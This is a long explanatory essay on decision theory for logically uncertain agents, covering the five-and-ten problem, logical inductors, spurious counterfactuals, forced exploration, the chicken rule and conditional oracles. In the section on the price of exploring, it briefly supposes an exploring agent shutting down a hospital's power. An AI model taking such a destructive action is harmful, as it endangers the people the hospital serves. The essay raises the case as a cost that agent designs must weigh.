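Keeping the opponent's action fixed gives the causal decision theorist's figures, while keeping the match or mismatch fixed gives the same figures as conditioning. Imaging therefore favours neither action until someone specifies an ordering. Since only one of the four combinations of outputs is logically possible, this must be an ordering of impossible worlds.

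Given an ordering, imaging can assign an expectation to an action the agent is certain it won't take, which conditioning can't do. For example, an agent certain that both programs will cooperate has no conditional expectation for defecting. If it instead images on defecting while holding fixed that the programs act alike, it moves all its credence to the case where both defect and expects a payoff of 1.

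Recent work on the probabilities of counterfactuals mostly favours this second kind of supposition. Berto and Özgün (2024), in *The method of thought experiments*, hold that a counterfactual is acceptable to the extent that imaging on its antecedent makes its consequent probable, provided the antecedent is on topic. Santorio (2025), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals Are Counterfactual Probabilities*, equates the probability of a counterfactual with the chance of its consequent when one counterfactually supposes its antecedent. To apply either view to outputs that a program does not produce, one would first need to know how to counterfactually suppose something impossible.

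### Does choosing require subjunctive supposition?

Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, explains why a semanticist might think that a conditioning agent is asking the wrong question. If we suppose that Shakespeare *didn't* write *Hamlet*, someone else probably did, but if we suppose that he *hadn't* written it, probably nobody would have. Conditional probability models the first kind of supposition well. Philosophers call this kind indicative, and it is useful for testing hypotheses. Schwarz associates the second, subjunctive kind with planning and decisions. He writes that to choose the best option, we should ask what each option would be likely to bring about.

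Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* has an example where the difference affects a choice. Learning that you own a Rolex is good evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer. Someone unsure of her own wealth who conditions on buying the watch will treat the purchase as good financial news.

A defender of conditioning can reply that choosing an action requires only a ranking. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent has to rank the $10 above the $5. Its conditional expectations let it do this without knowing what would be true in a world where its program outputs 5. This is a good reply to the complaint that the agent lacks truth conditions, but it does not answer Fusco's example, where conditioning produces a ranking and the objection is that the ranking is wrong. That dispute is about whether evidence is a good guide to action. A semantics for counterpossibles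 would not resolve it, because the semanticist would still have to decide what to keep fixed in the closest worlds.

The reply also applies only to choosing. Schwarz lists other uses of subjunctive supposition, including explanation, diagnosis and deciding who is liable for a bad outcome. An engineer investigating an accident may want to know whether it would have happened if the program had output something else. She already knows the actual output from the logs, so she has no uncertainty that would let her condition on a different one. A ranking of actions doesn't help her either, because there is no longer a choice to make.

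## What happens when the agent becomes confident of its own choice?

In the prisoner's dilemma against a similar program, the agent gave cooperating and defecting a credence of 0.5 each. Agents don't usually stay so undecided. A program that faces similar decisions repeatedly can learn how it tends to choose, and even in a single decision, its credence in one action may rise well before it acts. The expected utility conditional on any other action then depends on a very small share of the agent's credence, or on none.

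### When the credence is tiny

In ordinary probability theory, a small credence in A = a is not a problem by itself. If P(A = a) halves because the agent has become more confident of another action, its credence in "A = a and U = u" can halve too, leaving their ratio unchanged. But a logically uncertain agent has to estimate both credences, and the errors in its estimates need not shrink in proportion to the credences.

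Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem has utility U = A/10, so the $10 is worth 1 and the $5 is worth 0.5. Its credence in "A = 10 and U = 1" should then equal its credence in "A = 10". Suppose the first credence is too low by 0.0006, and the agent assigns the missing 0.0006 to "A = 10 and U = 0".

| Credence in A = 10 | Credence in A = 10 and U = 1 | E(U \| A = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4994 | 0.9988 |
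| 0.01 | 0.0094 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.4 |

In the last row, the agent expects 0.4 from the $10 and 0.5 from the $5, so it takes the $5. An error of e in the joint credence changes the conditional expectation by e / P(A = 10). This error would barely affect an undecided agent, but it changes the choice of an agent that is 99.9 per cent sure of taking the $5.

Logical induction does not rule out such errors. In the framework of Garrabrant and colleagues, credences are prices in a market. On day n, each sentence φ has a price P_n(φ), at which betting strategies called traders can buy or sell shares in φ. Each share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

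Suppose the agent faces a new five-and-ten problem every day, with output A_n and utility U_n on day n. The universe's code makes "A_n = 10" equivalent to "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1". A theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues implies that the difference between the prices of these two sentences approaches 0 as n grows. But if the agent takes the $5 every day, both prices approach 0 anyway, so their ratio can stay at 0.4, or at any other value between 0 and 1.

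### When the credence is zero

If P(A = a) is exactly 0, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Garrabrant and colleagues stipulate that when a condition has price 0, every sentence has a conditional price of 1. They did not design this convention for making decisions, and what follows is an inference from their definitions.

In their framework, the expected value on day n of a utility U between 0 and 1, written E_n(U), is the average price that day of the n sentences "U is greater than 0", "U is greater than 1/n", and so on up to "U is greater than (n − 1)/n". The conditional expectation E_n(U | A = a) is the average of their conditional prices. If "A = a" has price 0, each of these sentences has a conditional price of 1, so the average is 1. An action that the agent is sure it will not take therefore gets the highest possible expectation.

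With U = A/10, the $10 also has an expectation of 1, and Garrabrant's program takes the $10 when there is a tie. But suppose each bill is worth half as much, so that the $10 gives 0.5 and the $5 gives 0.25. An agent that is certain it will take the $10 then expects 0.5 from the $10 and 1 from the $5, so it takes the $5, which makes its certainty wrong. If the price was 0 because the agent had proved that it would not take the $5, taking the $5 falsifies that theorem. An agent whose axioms are true therefore can't find such a proof in time to use it.

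Stipulating 0 instead of 1 would have the opposite effect. An action the agent was sure not to take would look as bad as possible, so the agent would avoid it, and its certainty would turn out to be correct. Neither value depends on what the $5 is worth.

Credences of exactly zero should be uncommon, since Garrabrant and colleagues want a good reasoner to avoid extreme credences in claims it has neither proved nor disproved. Very small credences are harder to avoid, and they can keep an agent taking the $5 forever.

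### The rigged logical inductor

Garrabrant constructs such a case in a post on logical inductor decision theory. Every day, the agent runs the program given earlier on that day's prices, comparing E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) with E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), where U_n is again A_n/10. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which the agent takes the $5, rather than eventually taking the $10 every day as one would hope.

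The market is much like the one that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, except that a single trader starts with most of the money. Every day, this trader spends its money on conditional contracts, which, like de Finetti's bets, lapse if their condition turns out false. Its bets keep E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) near 0.5 and E_n(U_n | A_n = 10) near 0, and no other trader has enough money to move these expectations much.

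The agent compares 0.5 with roughly 0 and takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate, because the utility really is 0.5, so it loses nothing on them. Its bets about the $10 were wildly inaccurate, but they lapse because the agent did not take the $10. The trader therefore still has its money the next day, and does the same again. (This assumes that the market learns A_n and U_n before the next round. If it learns them later, the trader can use the same trick on a more widely spaced series of days.)

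A competing trader might know that the $10 is worth 1. It would buy a claim on U_n, conditional on A_n = 10, at a price near 0. But that bet lapses too, so the trader gets its stake back, makes no profit, and never accumulates enough money to outbid the wealthy trader. The definition of a logical inductor excludes only prices that some trader can exploit, and no trader can profit from correcting an expectation about something that never happens.

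In the worrying case of the five-and-ten problem, the agent rightly expects to take the $5 and has absurd expectations about the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such expectations "spurious counterfactuals" and observe that, by steering the agent away from an action, they may remove the feedback that would have corrected them. More thinking doesn't necessarily help, because the agent can become more certain of its output without testing its beliefs about the alternative.

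The construction shows that being a logical inductor doesn't guarantee sensible choices, but not how often a logical inductor would go wrong without a rigged starting point. Under Garrabrant's post, one reader asked whether the wealthy trader was representative of the difficulty. Someone replied that the dynamics of these markets are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider something like the worst case. The replier expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, but called the question difficult.

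The same reader proposed giving money to traders that would bet on every action, so that the market always gave each action some minimum probability and the denominator never got too small. But this wouldn't bankrupt the wealthy trader, because its bets about the $10 lapse whenever the agent takes the $5, whatever probability the market gave to taking the $10. To make that trader lose money, the agent has to take the $10 sometimes, which is the idea behind exploration.

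### Eisenstat's repair

Sam Eisenstat commented on the post that this particular example has a simpler solution. The solution is to require a price of 1 for every sentence already proved, and to require the market's prices to be propositionally consistent, meaning they obey the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not" exactly.

The repair works because the universe is simple enough for a short proof to show that if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1. This implication therefore has price 1, and propositional consistency gives "A_n = 10 and U_n is not 1" a price of 0. All the credence in A_n = 10, however small, is therefore on U_n = 1, and the conditional expectation is exactly 1. The wealthy trader can still make A_n = 10 look very unlikely, but it can no longer make the agent undervalue the $10. The same reasoning fixes the expectation for the $5 at 0.5, so the agent takes the $10.

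Eisenstat did not think this solved the general problem. He regarded the five-and-ten problem as an illustration. Logical induction would be useful mainly in decisions where the agent can't prove, with the computing power it has, what utility follows from each action, and must generalise from experience. He thought these cases would probably need new ideas.

The prisoner's dilemma against a similar program is a case of this sort. Suppose the agent's credence that it will cooperate has fallen to 0.001. If it divides this into 0.0009 for the opponent cooperating and 0.0001 for the opponent defecting, it still expects 2.7 from cooperating. If the division is instead 0.0003 and 0.0007, it expects 0.9, which is less than the 1.4 it expects from defecting. Both divisions are propositionally consistent, and Eisenstat's requirements don't favour either unless the agent can prove something about how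 the two outputs are related. An agent with the second division defects, and learns nothing about what its opponent does when it cooperates.

### Should a deliberating agent predict itself at all?

These difficulties all involve the agent's credence about its own output. Some philosophers think an agent shouldn't have such a credence while it is deciding. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this in the 1970s, and Isaac Levi later defended it under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Neither objected to other people predicting what the agent will do.

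Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis that deliberating agents can't predict their own choices. In the weak version, a deliberating agent never gives any of its options a credence of 0 or 1; in the strong version, it gives them no credence at all. The weak version would suit an agent that conditions on its options, since its conditional expectations would always be defined, though they could still be badly wrong. Under the strong version, the formula for those expectations would have no denominator, because the denominator is the agent's credence in the option.

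One group of arguments for the strong thesis assumes that credences correspond to betting rates. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain should be willing to pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Spohn pointed out that bets on one's own actions don't work like this. Suppose someone offers the agent in the five-and-ten problem a ticket that costs $10 and pays $16 if it takes the $5. The agent should buy the ticket and take the $5, which leaves it $11 better off. If the ticket costs $5 and pays $8, the agent should refuse it, because buying it and taking the $5 would leave the agent only $8 better off, and it can have $10 without the ticket. The price is 62.5 per cent of the prize in both cases, but the agent should buy only if the profit on the ticket exceeds $5. The agent therefore has no betting rate for taking the $5 and, Spohn concluded, no credence that it will.

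Rabinowicz objects that this argument assumes the agent is certain to take the $5 once it has bought the ticket. An agent can buy the ticket without having decided to take the $5, and if it doubts its later decision, it might sensibly decline even a profitable ticket. Being certain of its own rationality would remove those doubts. But if it could also work out which action was rational, it would be certain of what it would do, which even the weak thesis rules out.

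Levi used bets to reach a different conclusion, that an agent has no credences about which option it will take. Suppose the agent prefers the $10, and can buy a ticket for $1 that pays $1 if it takes the $10. Buying the ticket and taking the $10 is just as good as taking the $10 without it. Levi inferred that the agent's betting rate for taking the $10 must be 1, so its credence that it will take the $5 must be 0. He also held that an option is not open to an agent that is certain it won't take it. If an agent had credences about its options, then, only rational options would be open to it, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi rejected such credences because he thought the principles must sometimes rule something out.

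According to Rabinowicz, Levi's inference confuses doing two things together with doing one of them alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be ready to swerve and accelerate, but she won't want to accelerate if she doubts that she will swerve. Similarly, an agent with any doubt about taking the $10 has no reason to pay $1 for a ticket that can at best return the dollar.

Rabinowicz concedes that if credences were just betting rates, a deliberating agent would have no credences about its options, because offering it a bet changes what it is likely to do. He concludes that credences are not betting rates. Hájek agrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, and gives an example that doesn't involve choice. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so.

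This reply needs some adjustment for a logical inductor, because its credences are prices by definition. The traders, not the agent, place the bets, and their winnings don't count towards U, so a bet on A = 5 gives the agent no motive to take the $5. But bets move the prices from which the agent calculates its expectations, so a bet can still change what the agent does, as the wealthy trader's bets do in Garrabrant's example.

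### Knowing that one is rational without knowing what is rational

Hájek has another objection to Levi that applies directly to logical uncertainty. Even if an agent is certain that it will choose rationally, it may not yet know which choice is rational, and it may deliberate to learn this. Until it finds out, the inadmissible options remain possible as far as it knows. Levi might answer that an ideally rational agent sees at once which options are rational, but Hájek says that such an agent doesn't deliberate at all. He cites Stalnaker's similar remark that a deductively omniscient agent doesn't need to work things out by deliberating.

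A conditioning agent is in this position until it works out which of its expectations is higher. If Levi's argument works only for agents that have finished this calculation, it doesn't rule out these credences.

Spohn also had a simpler argument. To decide, an agent needs to know how good the results of each action would be. How likely it is to take the action makes no difference, so there is no reason to attribute to it a credence about what it will do. In a passage that *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes, the decision theorist James Joyce agrees that it would be absurd to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". But he thinks there is no need to ban the credence, as long as an action's probability plays no part in calculating its expected utility.

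The conditioning rule meets Joyce's requirement when the agent's credences are in the right proportions, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where growing confidence left both expectations unchanged. The rule fails the requirement when the joint credence contains a fixed error. In the table at the start of this section, the expected utility of the $10 falls from 0.9988 to 0.4 only because the agent becomes less likely to take it. The agent never reasons that it should leave the $10 because it will probably leave it, but its mistakes can have the same effect. Spohn's worry about the credence is more serious here than for an agent with perfect arithmetic.

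Rabinowicz gives some reasons for keeping these credences anyway. An agent that thinks it is very unlikely to choose an unattractive option can spend less time considering it. Credences about one's options also help to explain why some decisions are unstable. In one example, a man wants to avoid Death, who is good at predicting where he will go. As he becomes more inclined to flee to another city, he thinks it more likely that Death is waiting there, so he becomes more inclined to stay, and then the same thing happens in reverse. Hájek adds that in Skyrms's model of deliberation, an agent starts undecided and repeatedly raises its credence in the options that look better than its present state of indecision. Such a model can't describe deliberation without such credences. It also moves the agent towards near-certainty about its choice, where small errors matter most.

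### Liu and Price's defence

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend a version of the thesis that does not rely on bets. Hájek had objected that the thesis makes an agent's credences vanish when deliberation begins and reappear when it ends, although the agent has learned nothing that explains either change. Liu and Price reply that ordinary updating leaves similar gaps. Suppose Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch, and is now pacing the garden thinking about it. Reporting that she is 75 per cent confident would be misleading, but she has no new figure yet.

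Liu and Price also give a deeper reason, drawn from the philosopher Richard Moran. When someone asks herself what she believes about a question, she normally answers by considering the question itself. Similarly, when she asks herself what she is about to do, she normally answers by deciding. They imagine a bed and breakfast host asking a guest whether she will have toast, and also whether she expects to order toast today. The host could answer the second question from the guest's past breakfasts, but while the guest is still deciding, she can only treat it as a repeat of the first.

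But Liu and Price allow that the guest might remember an earlier estimate of what she would order, or carry a phone that predicts it. They don't count the phone's prediction as her credence, because the phone is not responsible for her decision. Someone who uses "agent" or "credence" more broadly may disagree, and Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about such words. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, they similarly argue that Joyce's rejection of the thesis depends on what he means by "intention", "prediction" and "belief".

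By this standard, the price of "A = 5" in a logical inductor might be more like the phone's prediction than like one of the guest's own credences. The comparison is imperfect because the guest can ignore her phone and think about toast, whereas a conditioning agent can choose only by consulting its prices. It never uses the price of "A = 5" as a reason for or against taking the $5, but it needs that price as the denominator when it calculates the conditional expectation.

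### What a ban would do to the conditioning rule

If the strong thesis is correct, the agent has no P(A = a) while it is deciding, so it can't calculate P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a). Hájek counts this against the thesis, because evidential decision theory, as usually understood, needs credences about options.

Rabinowicz describes a way out that Spohn had suggested. The agent could have credences about the consequences of each action, conditional on taking it, without assigning any unconditional probability to taking it. Rabinowicz would require only that some assignment of the missing credences be consistent with the ones the agent has. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent could keep its credences that its opponent cooperates, 0.9 if the agent cooperates and 0.1 if it defects, and so keep its expectations of 2.7 and 1.4. It could do this without assigning a probability to its own cooperation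 that could approach 0.

However, the gaps would have to spread well beyond the agent's own output. If A is the agent's cooperation and E is any event correlated with it, the rules of probability give

P(A) = (P(E) − P(E | not A)) / (P(E | A) − P(E | not A)).

Let E be the opponent's cooperation. If the agent gives E a credence of 0.5, then P(A) = (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5, which is a credence the ban forbids. The agent must therefore have no opinion about whether its opponent will cooperate, even though it can study the opponent's program as ordinary mathematics. Hájek makes the same objection using a twin who faces the same decision. To obey the ban, a logical inductor would have to remove the prices of all sentences correlated with the agent's output, often before it knew which sentences those were.

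Causal models offer another option to someone who accepts the ban. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) still gives the agent no beliefs about its own actions, but adds its decision to the causal model as a separate variable. In Newcomb's problem, the decision can then cause both the agent's action and the predictor's forecast, if the agent was committed to its choice early enough. On this basis Spohn, who had defended taking both boxes since 1976, came to recommend taking only one. His model connects choice and prediction through causal arrows rather than credences about the action, so using it requires knowing where the arrows go.

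Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. An agent could then have a conditional credence even when the condition has probability 0 or no probability. This would remove the 0/0 but not determine what the value should be. The agent in Garrabrant's example could have a basic conditional expectation of nearly 0 for taking the $10, and as long as it kept taking the $5, every bet that might have corrected that expectation would still be called off.

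## Can forced exploration or a limit keep the conditional expectations accurate?

One way to correct an agent's expectations about actions it never takes is to force it to take each action occasionally, regardless of the outcome it expects. Another is to leave its behaviour unchanged, assign the untaken action a small probability, and define the missing expectation as the limit of the conditional expectation as that probability shrinks to zero.

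### An agent that sometimes ignores its expectations

Garrabrant's exploring agent faces the same daily five-and-ten problem as before, with U_n = A_n/10. It also has a small threshold ε, say 0.01. Each day it goes through three steps in order:

1. If P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, take the $5.
2. If P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, take the $10.
3. Otherwise, take the $5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and the $10 if not.

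Steps 1 and 2 are exploration, because they ignore the expected utilities. The program is deterministic, and it explores an action only when the market price of taking that action is below ε, so exploration is always unexpected. If traders could tell that the agent was about to take the $5, they would buy shares in "A_n = 5" until the price rose above ε, and the condition for exploring would no longer hold.

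The agent reaches step 3 only on days when both prices are at least ε. An error of e in a joint credence therefore changes a conditional expectation by at most e/ε. With ε = 0.01 and the error of 0.0006 from the earlier example, the agent expects at least 0.94 from the $10, well above the 0.5 it should expect from the $5. As n grows, logical induction drives e towards 0 while ε stays the same, so from some day on, the agent takes the $10 whenever it reaches step 3.

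After that, the agent takes the $5 only when the price of "A_n = 5" is below ε. If it did so on much more than a fraction ε of all days, a trader could get rich by buying "A_n = 5" at those prices. So the fraction of days so far on which the agent takes the $5 can't stay clearly above ε forever.

Exploration also ruins the wealthy trader that kept Garrabrant's earlier agent taking the $5. That trader sold claims on U_n, conditional on A_n = 10, for almost nothing. With exploration, the agent sometimes takes the $10, and each of those claims then pays $1.

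### The chicken rule

Agents that choose by searching for proofs can use a similar device, the chicken rule. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action, which makes the proved statement false. An agent whose axioms prove only truths will never find such a proof, so it never takes an action because of this rule. A commenter on Jessica Taylor's post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* described this as "in effect blackmailing the world model".

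Garrabrant's agent does carry out its threat, on up to about a fraction ε of days, because a low price is not a proof and the market can be wrong about a single day. But using ε as the threshold, rather than 0, avoids a paradox. Suppose an agent could look up the exact probability of its own actions, and took a certain action if and only if that probability was 0. If the probability is 0, the agent takes the action, so the probability should have been 1. If it is anything else, the agent doesn't take the action, so it should have been 0. Someone in the same discussion pointed out this paradox and suggested that proof-based agents escape it only because their axioms leave some questions open. With a threshold of ε, the price can hover near ε while the agent explores on some days and not on others.

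A reader of Garrabrant's post noted that agents don't need the chicken rule if they have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program stops. The reader took this to mean that the problem comes from approximating such an agent rather than from the agent itself.

### The price of exploring

Some actions are disastrous even if taken once. An agent that makes a thousand decisions a day with ε = 0.001 may explore about once a day, and it might shut down a hospital's power when it does. Lowering ε makes disasters rarer, but an agent that runs for long enough will still cause one. A lower ε also gives the agent less experience of the actions it avoids.

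Readers of *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a post about testing agents on their expectations for untaken actions, argued about whether exploration is a hack. One thought that a good theory should need only the uncertainty an agent already has because it hasn't finished thinking and might still find a good argument for any option. Another asked why, in that case, exploration is part of nearly every algorithm for multi-armed bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs it has to learn. The answer was that a bandit algorithm explores in early rounds to gain information for later ones, while an agent that makes a single decision has no later rounds and would explore only to make its own expectations well defined.

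According to that reply, exploration does help an agent in Garrabrant's position, which faces similar problems every day. But such an agent has another difficulty, which would remain even if it lost nothing by exploring.

### When an explored action differs from a chosen one

The agent can now take the same action either because it has the highest expected utility or because an exploration step selected it. The two cases may differ in how long the program runs and, more importantly, in how easily others can predict the action.

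An extreme case is a troll that guards a bridge and attacks only those who cross to explore. An agent that learns from its crossings will conclude that crossing is dangerous and never choose to cross, even though choosing to cross would be safe. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* dismisses problems in which a troll punishes exploration as unfair. But a predictor can mislead the agent in much the same way without intending to punish it.

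Suppose the agent repeatedly plays the earlier prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. At first both cooperate and get 3. One day the agent defects to explore. The opponent could not foresee this, so it cooperates, and the agent gets 5. After enough such days, the agent expects about 5 from defecting and starts to defect by choice. The opponent learns to predict this and defects too, so both get 1. When the agent now explores by cooperating, it gets 0, so it keeps defecting. The estimate it formed by exploring was accurate for defections the opponent could not foresee, but the opponent could foresee them once the agent chose to defect regularly.

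Garrabrant's other example makes the market itself the predictor. The agent is the same, but its utility is now

U_n = (A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000.

The agent gets a little more for taking the $10, and far more if the market assigns a high probability to its taking the $5. This is close to Newcomb's problem, except that the predictor has exactly the same information as the agent. The exploring agent settles on the $10, even though it would get more by always taking the $5. Ignoring exploration, an agent that always took the $5 would push the price of "A_n = 5" to 1 and get (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105 a day, while one that always took the $10 would push the price to 0 and get 10/1000 = 0.010.

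The table shows what each action yields when ε is 0.01, first for an agent that takes the $5 on 99 per cent of days and then for one that takes the $10 that often.

| Usual action | Price of "A_n = 5" | Utility from the $5 | Utility from the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| $10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

On any one day, the price is a fixed number p that the agent can look up. Taking the $5 yields a utility of (5 + 100p)/1000 and taking the $10 yields (10 + 100p)/1000, which is 0.005 more. Exploring doesn't change p, because the market can't predict when the agent will explore. An agent in the first row finds that the $10 yields slightly more on the days when it explores, and switches to taking it. The price then falls from 0.99 to 0.01, and the agent's daily utility drops from 0.104 to 0.011. If it explores the $5 after that, it gets only 0.006, so it has no reason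 to switch back.

The agent's conditional expectations are accurate here, since on each day the $10 is worth 0.005 more at that day's price. But these expectations leave out the effect of the agent's usual choice on the price. A causal decision theorist would approve of taking the $10, because the price is already set when the agent chooses. However, conditioning was attractive partly because it let the agent's choice count as evidence about what others had predicted, and an action taken to explore is no evidence of that.

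Garrabrant observes that this difficulty disappears when the predictor is powerful enough to predict exploration. If the formula uses the predictor's forecast instead of the price, exploring the $5 yields 0.105 and exploring the $10 yields 0.010, so the agent learns to take the $5.

An agent can also make its exploration easier to predict. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes early exploration, in which an early stage of the logical inductor determines whether the agent will explore, so later prices can reflect that decision. But on a day without exploration, those prices assign almost no probability to the actions the agent won't take, so conditioning on those actions again means dividing by nearly zero.

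The post turns this dilemma into a test. The agent receives a prior that accurately describes its own behaviour, including exploration, and an observation from which it can infer whether it will explore this time. It must state what it expects from each action. An agent that conditions the prior and ignores the observation does reasonably well, but it loses all the other information in the observation. If it updates on the observation instead, it assigns probability zero to some actions.

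### Letting the probability shrink to zero

Paul Christiano met the same problem when he defended EDT. In *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018), he acknowledges that his earlier post on the subject left out an important argument for CDT, which is that EDT can involve conditioning on something impossible.

Taylor had made this argument in a comment on Christiano's defence of EDT, and later quoted the comment in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. In her example, an agent is certain it will take the $5. CDT still gives this agent an expectation for the $10, by supposing that something breaks a physical law. Taylor added that an EDT agent that tried to consider every possible world would never finish, because each world contains a copy of the agent doing the same thing. The agent needs a fixed point, which is a set of beliefs and a way of behaving that agree with each other.

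The five-and-ten problem has two such fixed points. In one, the agent always takes the $10 and expects something bad from the $5. In the other, it always takes the $5 and expects something bad from the $10. Taylor noticed that the second is extremely unstable. If the agent gives any nonzero probability to taking the $10, its conditional expectations become correct and it prefers the $10. This holds for an agent that calculates its probabilities exactly, which a logical inductor does not do.

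Her solution uses a conditional oracle, an imaginary device that compares conditional probabilities. The agent asks the oracle whether winning is more likely given one action or given the other, and takes the action the answer indicates. The oracle answers questions about programs that can consult it, so its answers have to be correct about a world that depends on those answers. The answers may also be random, so Taylor describes them with a probability distribution over all the ways an oracle could answer.

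The construction has three parts. Taylor begins with distributions that give every way of answering some probability. Under these, the agent takes each bill with some probability, so every conditional probability is defined. She then pairs each distribution with another whose answers about the first are accurate. Finally, she lets both members of the pair approach a limit, and looks for a distribution that counts as accurate about itself by this standard. (She also allows weighted averages of such limits, so that she can apply a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a suitable distribution exists.)

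Suppose the $10 counts as a win and the $5 as a loss. Throughout the sequence, the agent's conditional probability of winning is 1 if it takes the $10 and 0 if it takes the $5. Every accurate answer therefore favours the $10, and so does the limit. The agent takes the $10 with probability 1 and never has to take the $5 to learn its value.

Taylor compares the result to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced into game theory in 1975. In an ordinary equilibrium, a player's plan for a situation that never arises can be absurd, because it doesn't affect the player's payoff. Selten imagined that every player's hand trembles, so each available move has a small chance of happening by mistake. He kept only the equilibria that are limits of such trembling play as the chance of a mistake goes to zero.

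Karl Popper's axioms for probability already keep conditional probabilities defined by making them basic, as Hájek prefers. Another way is to allow infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. If δ is infinitesimal and both "A = 5" and "A = 5 and U = 5" have probability δ, then P(U = 5 | A = 5) is δ/δ = 1. One can think of an infinitesimal probability as standing for a sequence of ordinary probabilities that approach zero, so this idea resembles Taylor's limit.

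### Different limits give different answers

Taking a limit solves the five-and-ten problem because every sequence that respects the universe's code gives the same expectations. In the prisoner's dilemma against a similar program, however, the expectations depend on which sequence one takes.

Suppose the agent is certain that both programs cooperate. Then it expects 3 from cooperating. We can find its expectation for defecting by giving defection a small probability δ. In the table's middle column, the programs share any mistake, so they always act alike. In the last column, they make mistakes independently.

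| | Mistakes shared | Mistakes independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 − δ | (1 − δ)² |
| Only the agent defects | 0 | δ(1 − δ) |
| Only the opponent defects | 0 | δ(1 − δ) |
| Both defect | δ | δ² |
| Expected from defecting | 1 | 5 − 4δ |
| Limit as δ goes to 0 | 1 | 5 |

The credences in both columns approach the same limit, with all the probability on mutual cooperation. But the expectation for defecting is 1 in the middle column and approaches 5 in the last, so the agent cooperates under one sequence and defects under the other. Sequences that mix the two kinds of mistake can produce any value in between. If the mistakes are independent, the limit has the same defect as exploration, because an accidental defection is no evidence of what the opponent will do.

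Choosing a sequence here means deciding what should remain true if the agent had defected, as a semanticist does when ordering impossible worlds. If the sequence is determined by the agent's beliefs about how similar the two programs are, conditioning keeps its advantage, but the limit then only reflects a judgement the agent had already made.

Taylor found that her construction could go wrong for a similar reason. It handles two actions at a time, so with three actions she divides the choice between two agents. In her example, the first agent can stop, for a utility of 0, or pass control to a second agent, which chooses between utilities of 1/2 and 1. In one stable outcome, the first agent passes control and the second always chooses 1/2, because it believes that if it chose 1, the first would stop. Taylor had expected the limit to make the second agent choose 1.

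A limit can support such a belief. Suppose the second agent chooses 1 only by mistake. Let δ be the probability that the first agent stops and the second chooses 1, and let δ² be the probability that the first passes control and the second chooses 1. Both go to zero, but given that the second agent chooses 1, the first stops with probability δ/(δ + δ²) = 1/(1 + δ), which approaches 1. The second agent's expectation for choosing 1 therefore approaches 0, and 1/2 looks better. Taylor describes this as an irrational threat that matters although it has probability 0. She suggests that an oracle that compares more than two options at once could fix the three-action case, but considers the problem serious for multi-step decisions and for games with a shared payoff.

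She also left open whether the approach could work under logical uncertainty, where the errors in the joint prices may not shrink faster than the untaken action's price.

### Paying hypotheses for promises they keep

One can also reward predictions that prove accurate, instead of repairing the expectation for an untaken action. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* applies this to logical inductors. Each trader receives a possible action as input and bets on what would be true if the agent took it. The agent sets up a separate market for each action, compares the expected utilities, and chooses. A trader's budget then depends only on its bets in the market for the action the agent took.

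Benson-Tilsen thinks this scheme probably still produces spurious counterfactuals. As long as the agent takes the $5, a trader's absurd bets about the $10 never affect the trader's budget.

In such schemes, an accurate prediction about the $10 cannot lead the agent to take it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) provides a way for accurate predictions to affect the agent's choice. Its agent faces a sequence of decisions, and each time it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define rewards for options the agent doesn't take.

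In the long run, a boundedly rational inductive agent's estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it receives. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent may keep rejecting it only if the agent has tested it by following its recommendations, and the rewards have fallen short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

In the five-and-ten problem, consider the hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1". It is right every time the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 1. The agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, so it must get 1 on average, which means it takes the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A hypothesis that predicts almost no reward for taking the $10, like the wealthy trader's bets, can't prevent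 this.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets small allowances, which add up to infinity over time, so even one that has lost all its wealth eventually gets another chance. The total allowance paid out per round goes to zero, so the agent can't keep overestimating its rewards by much.

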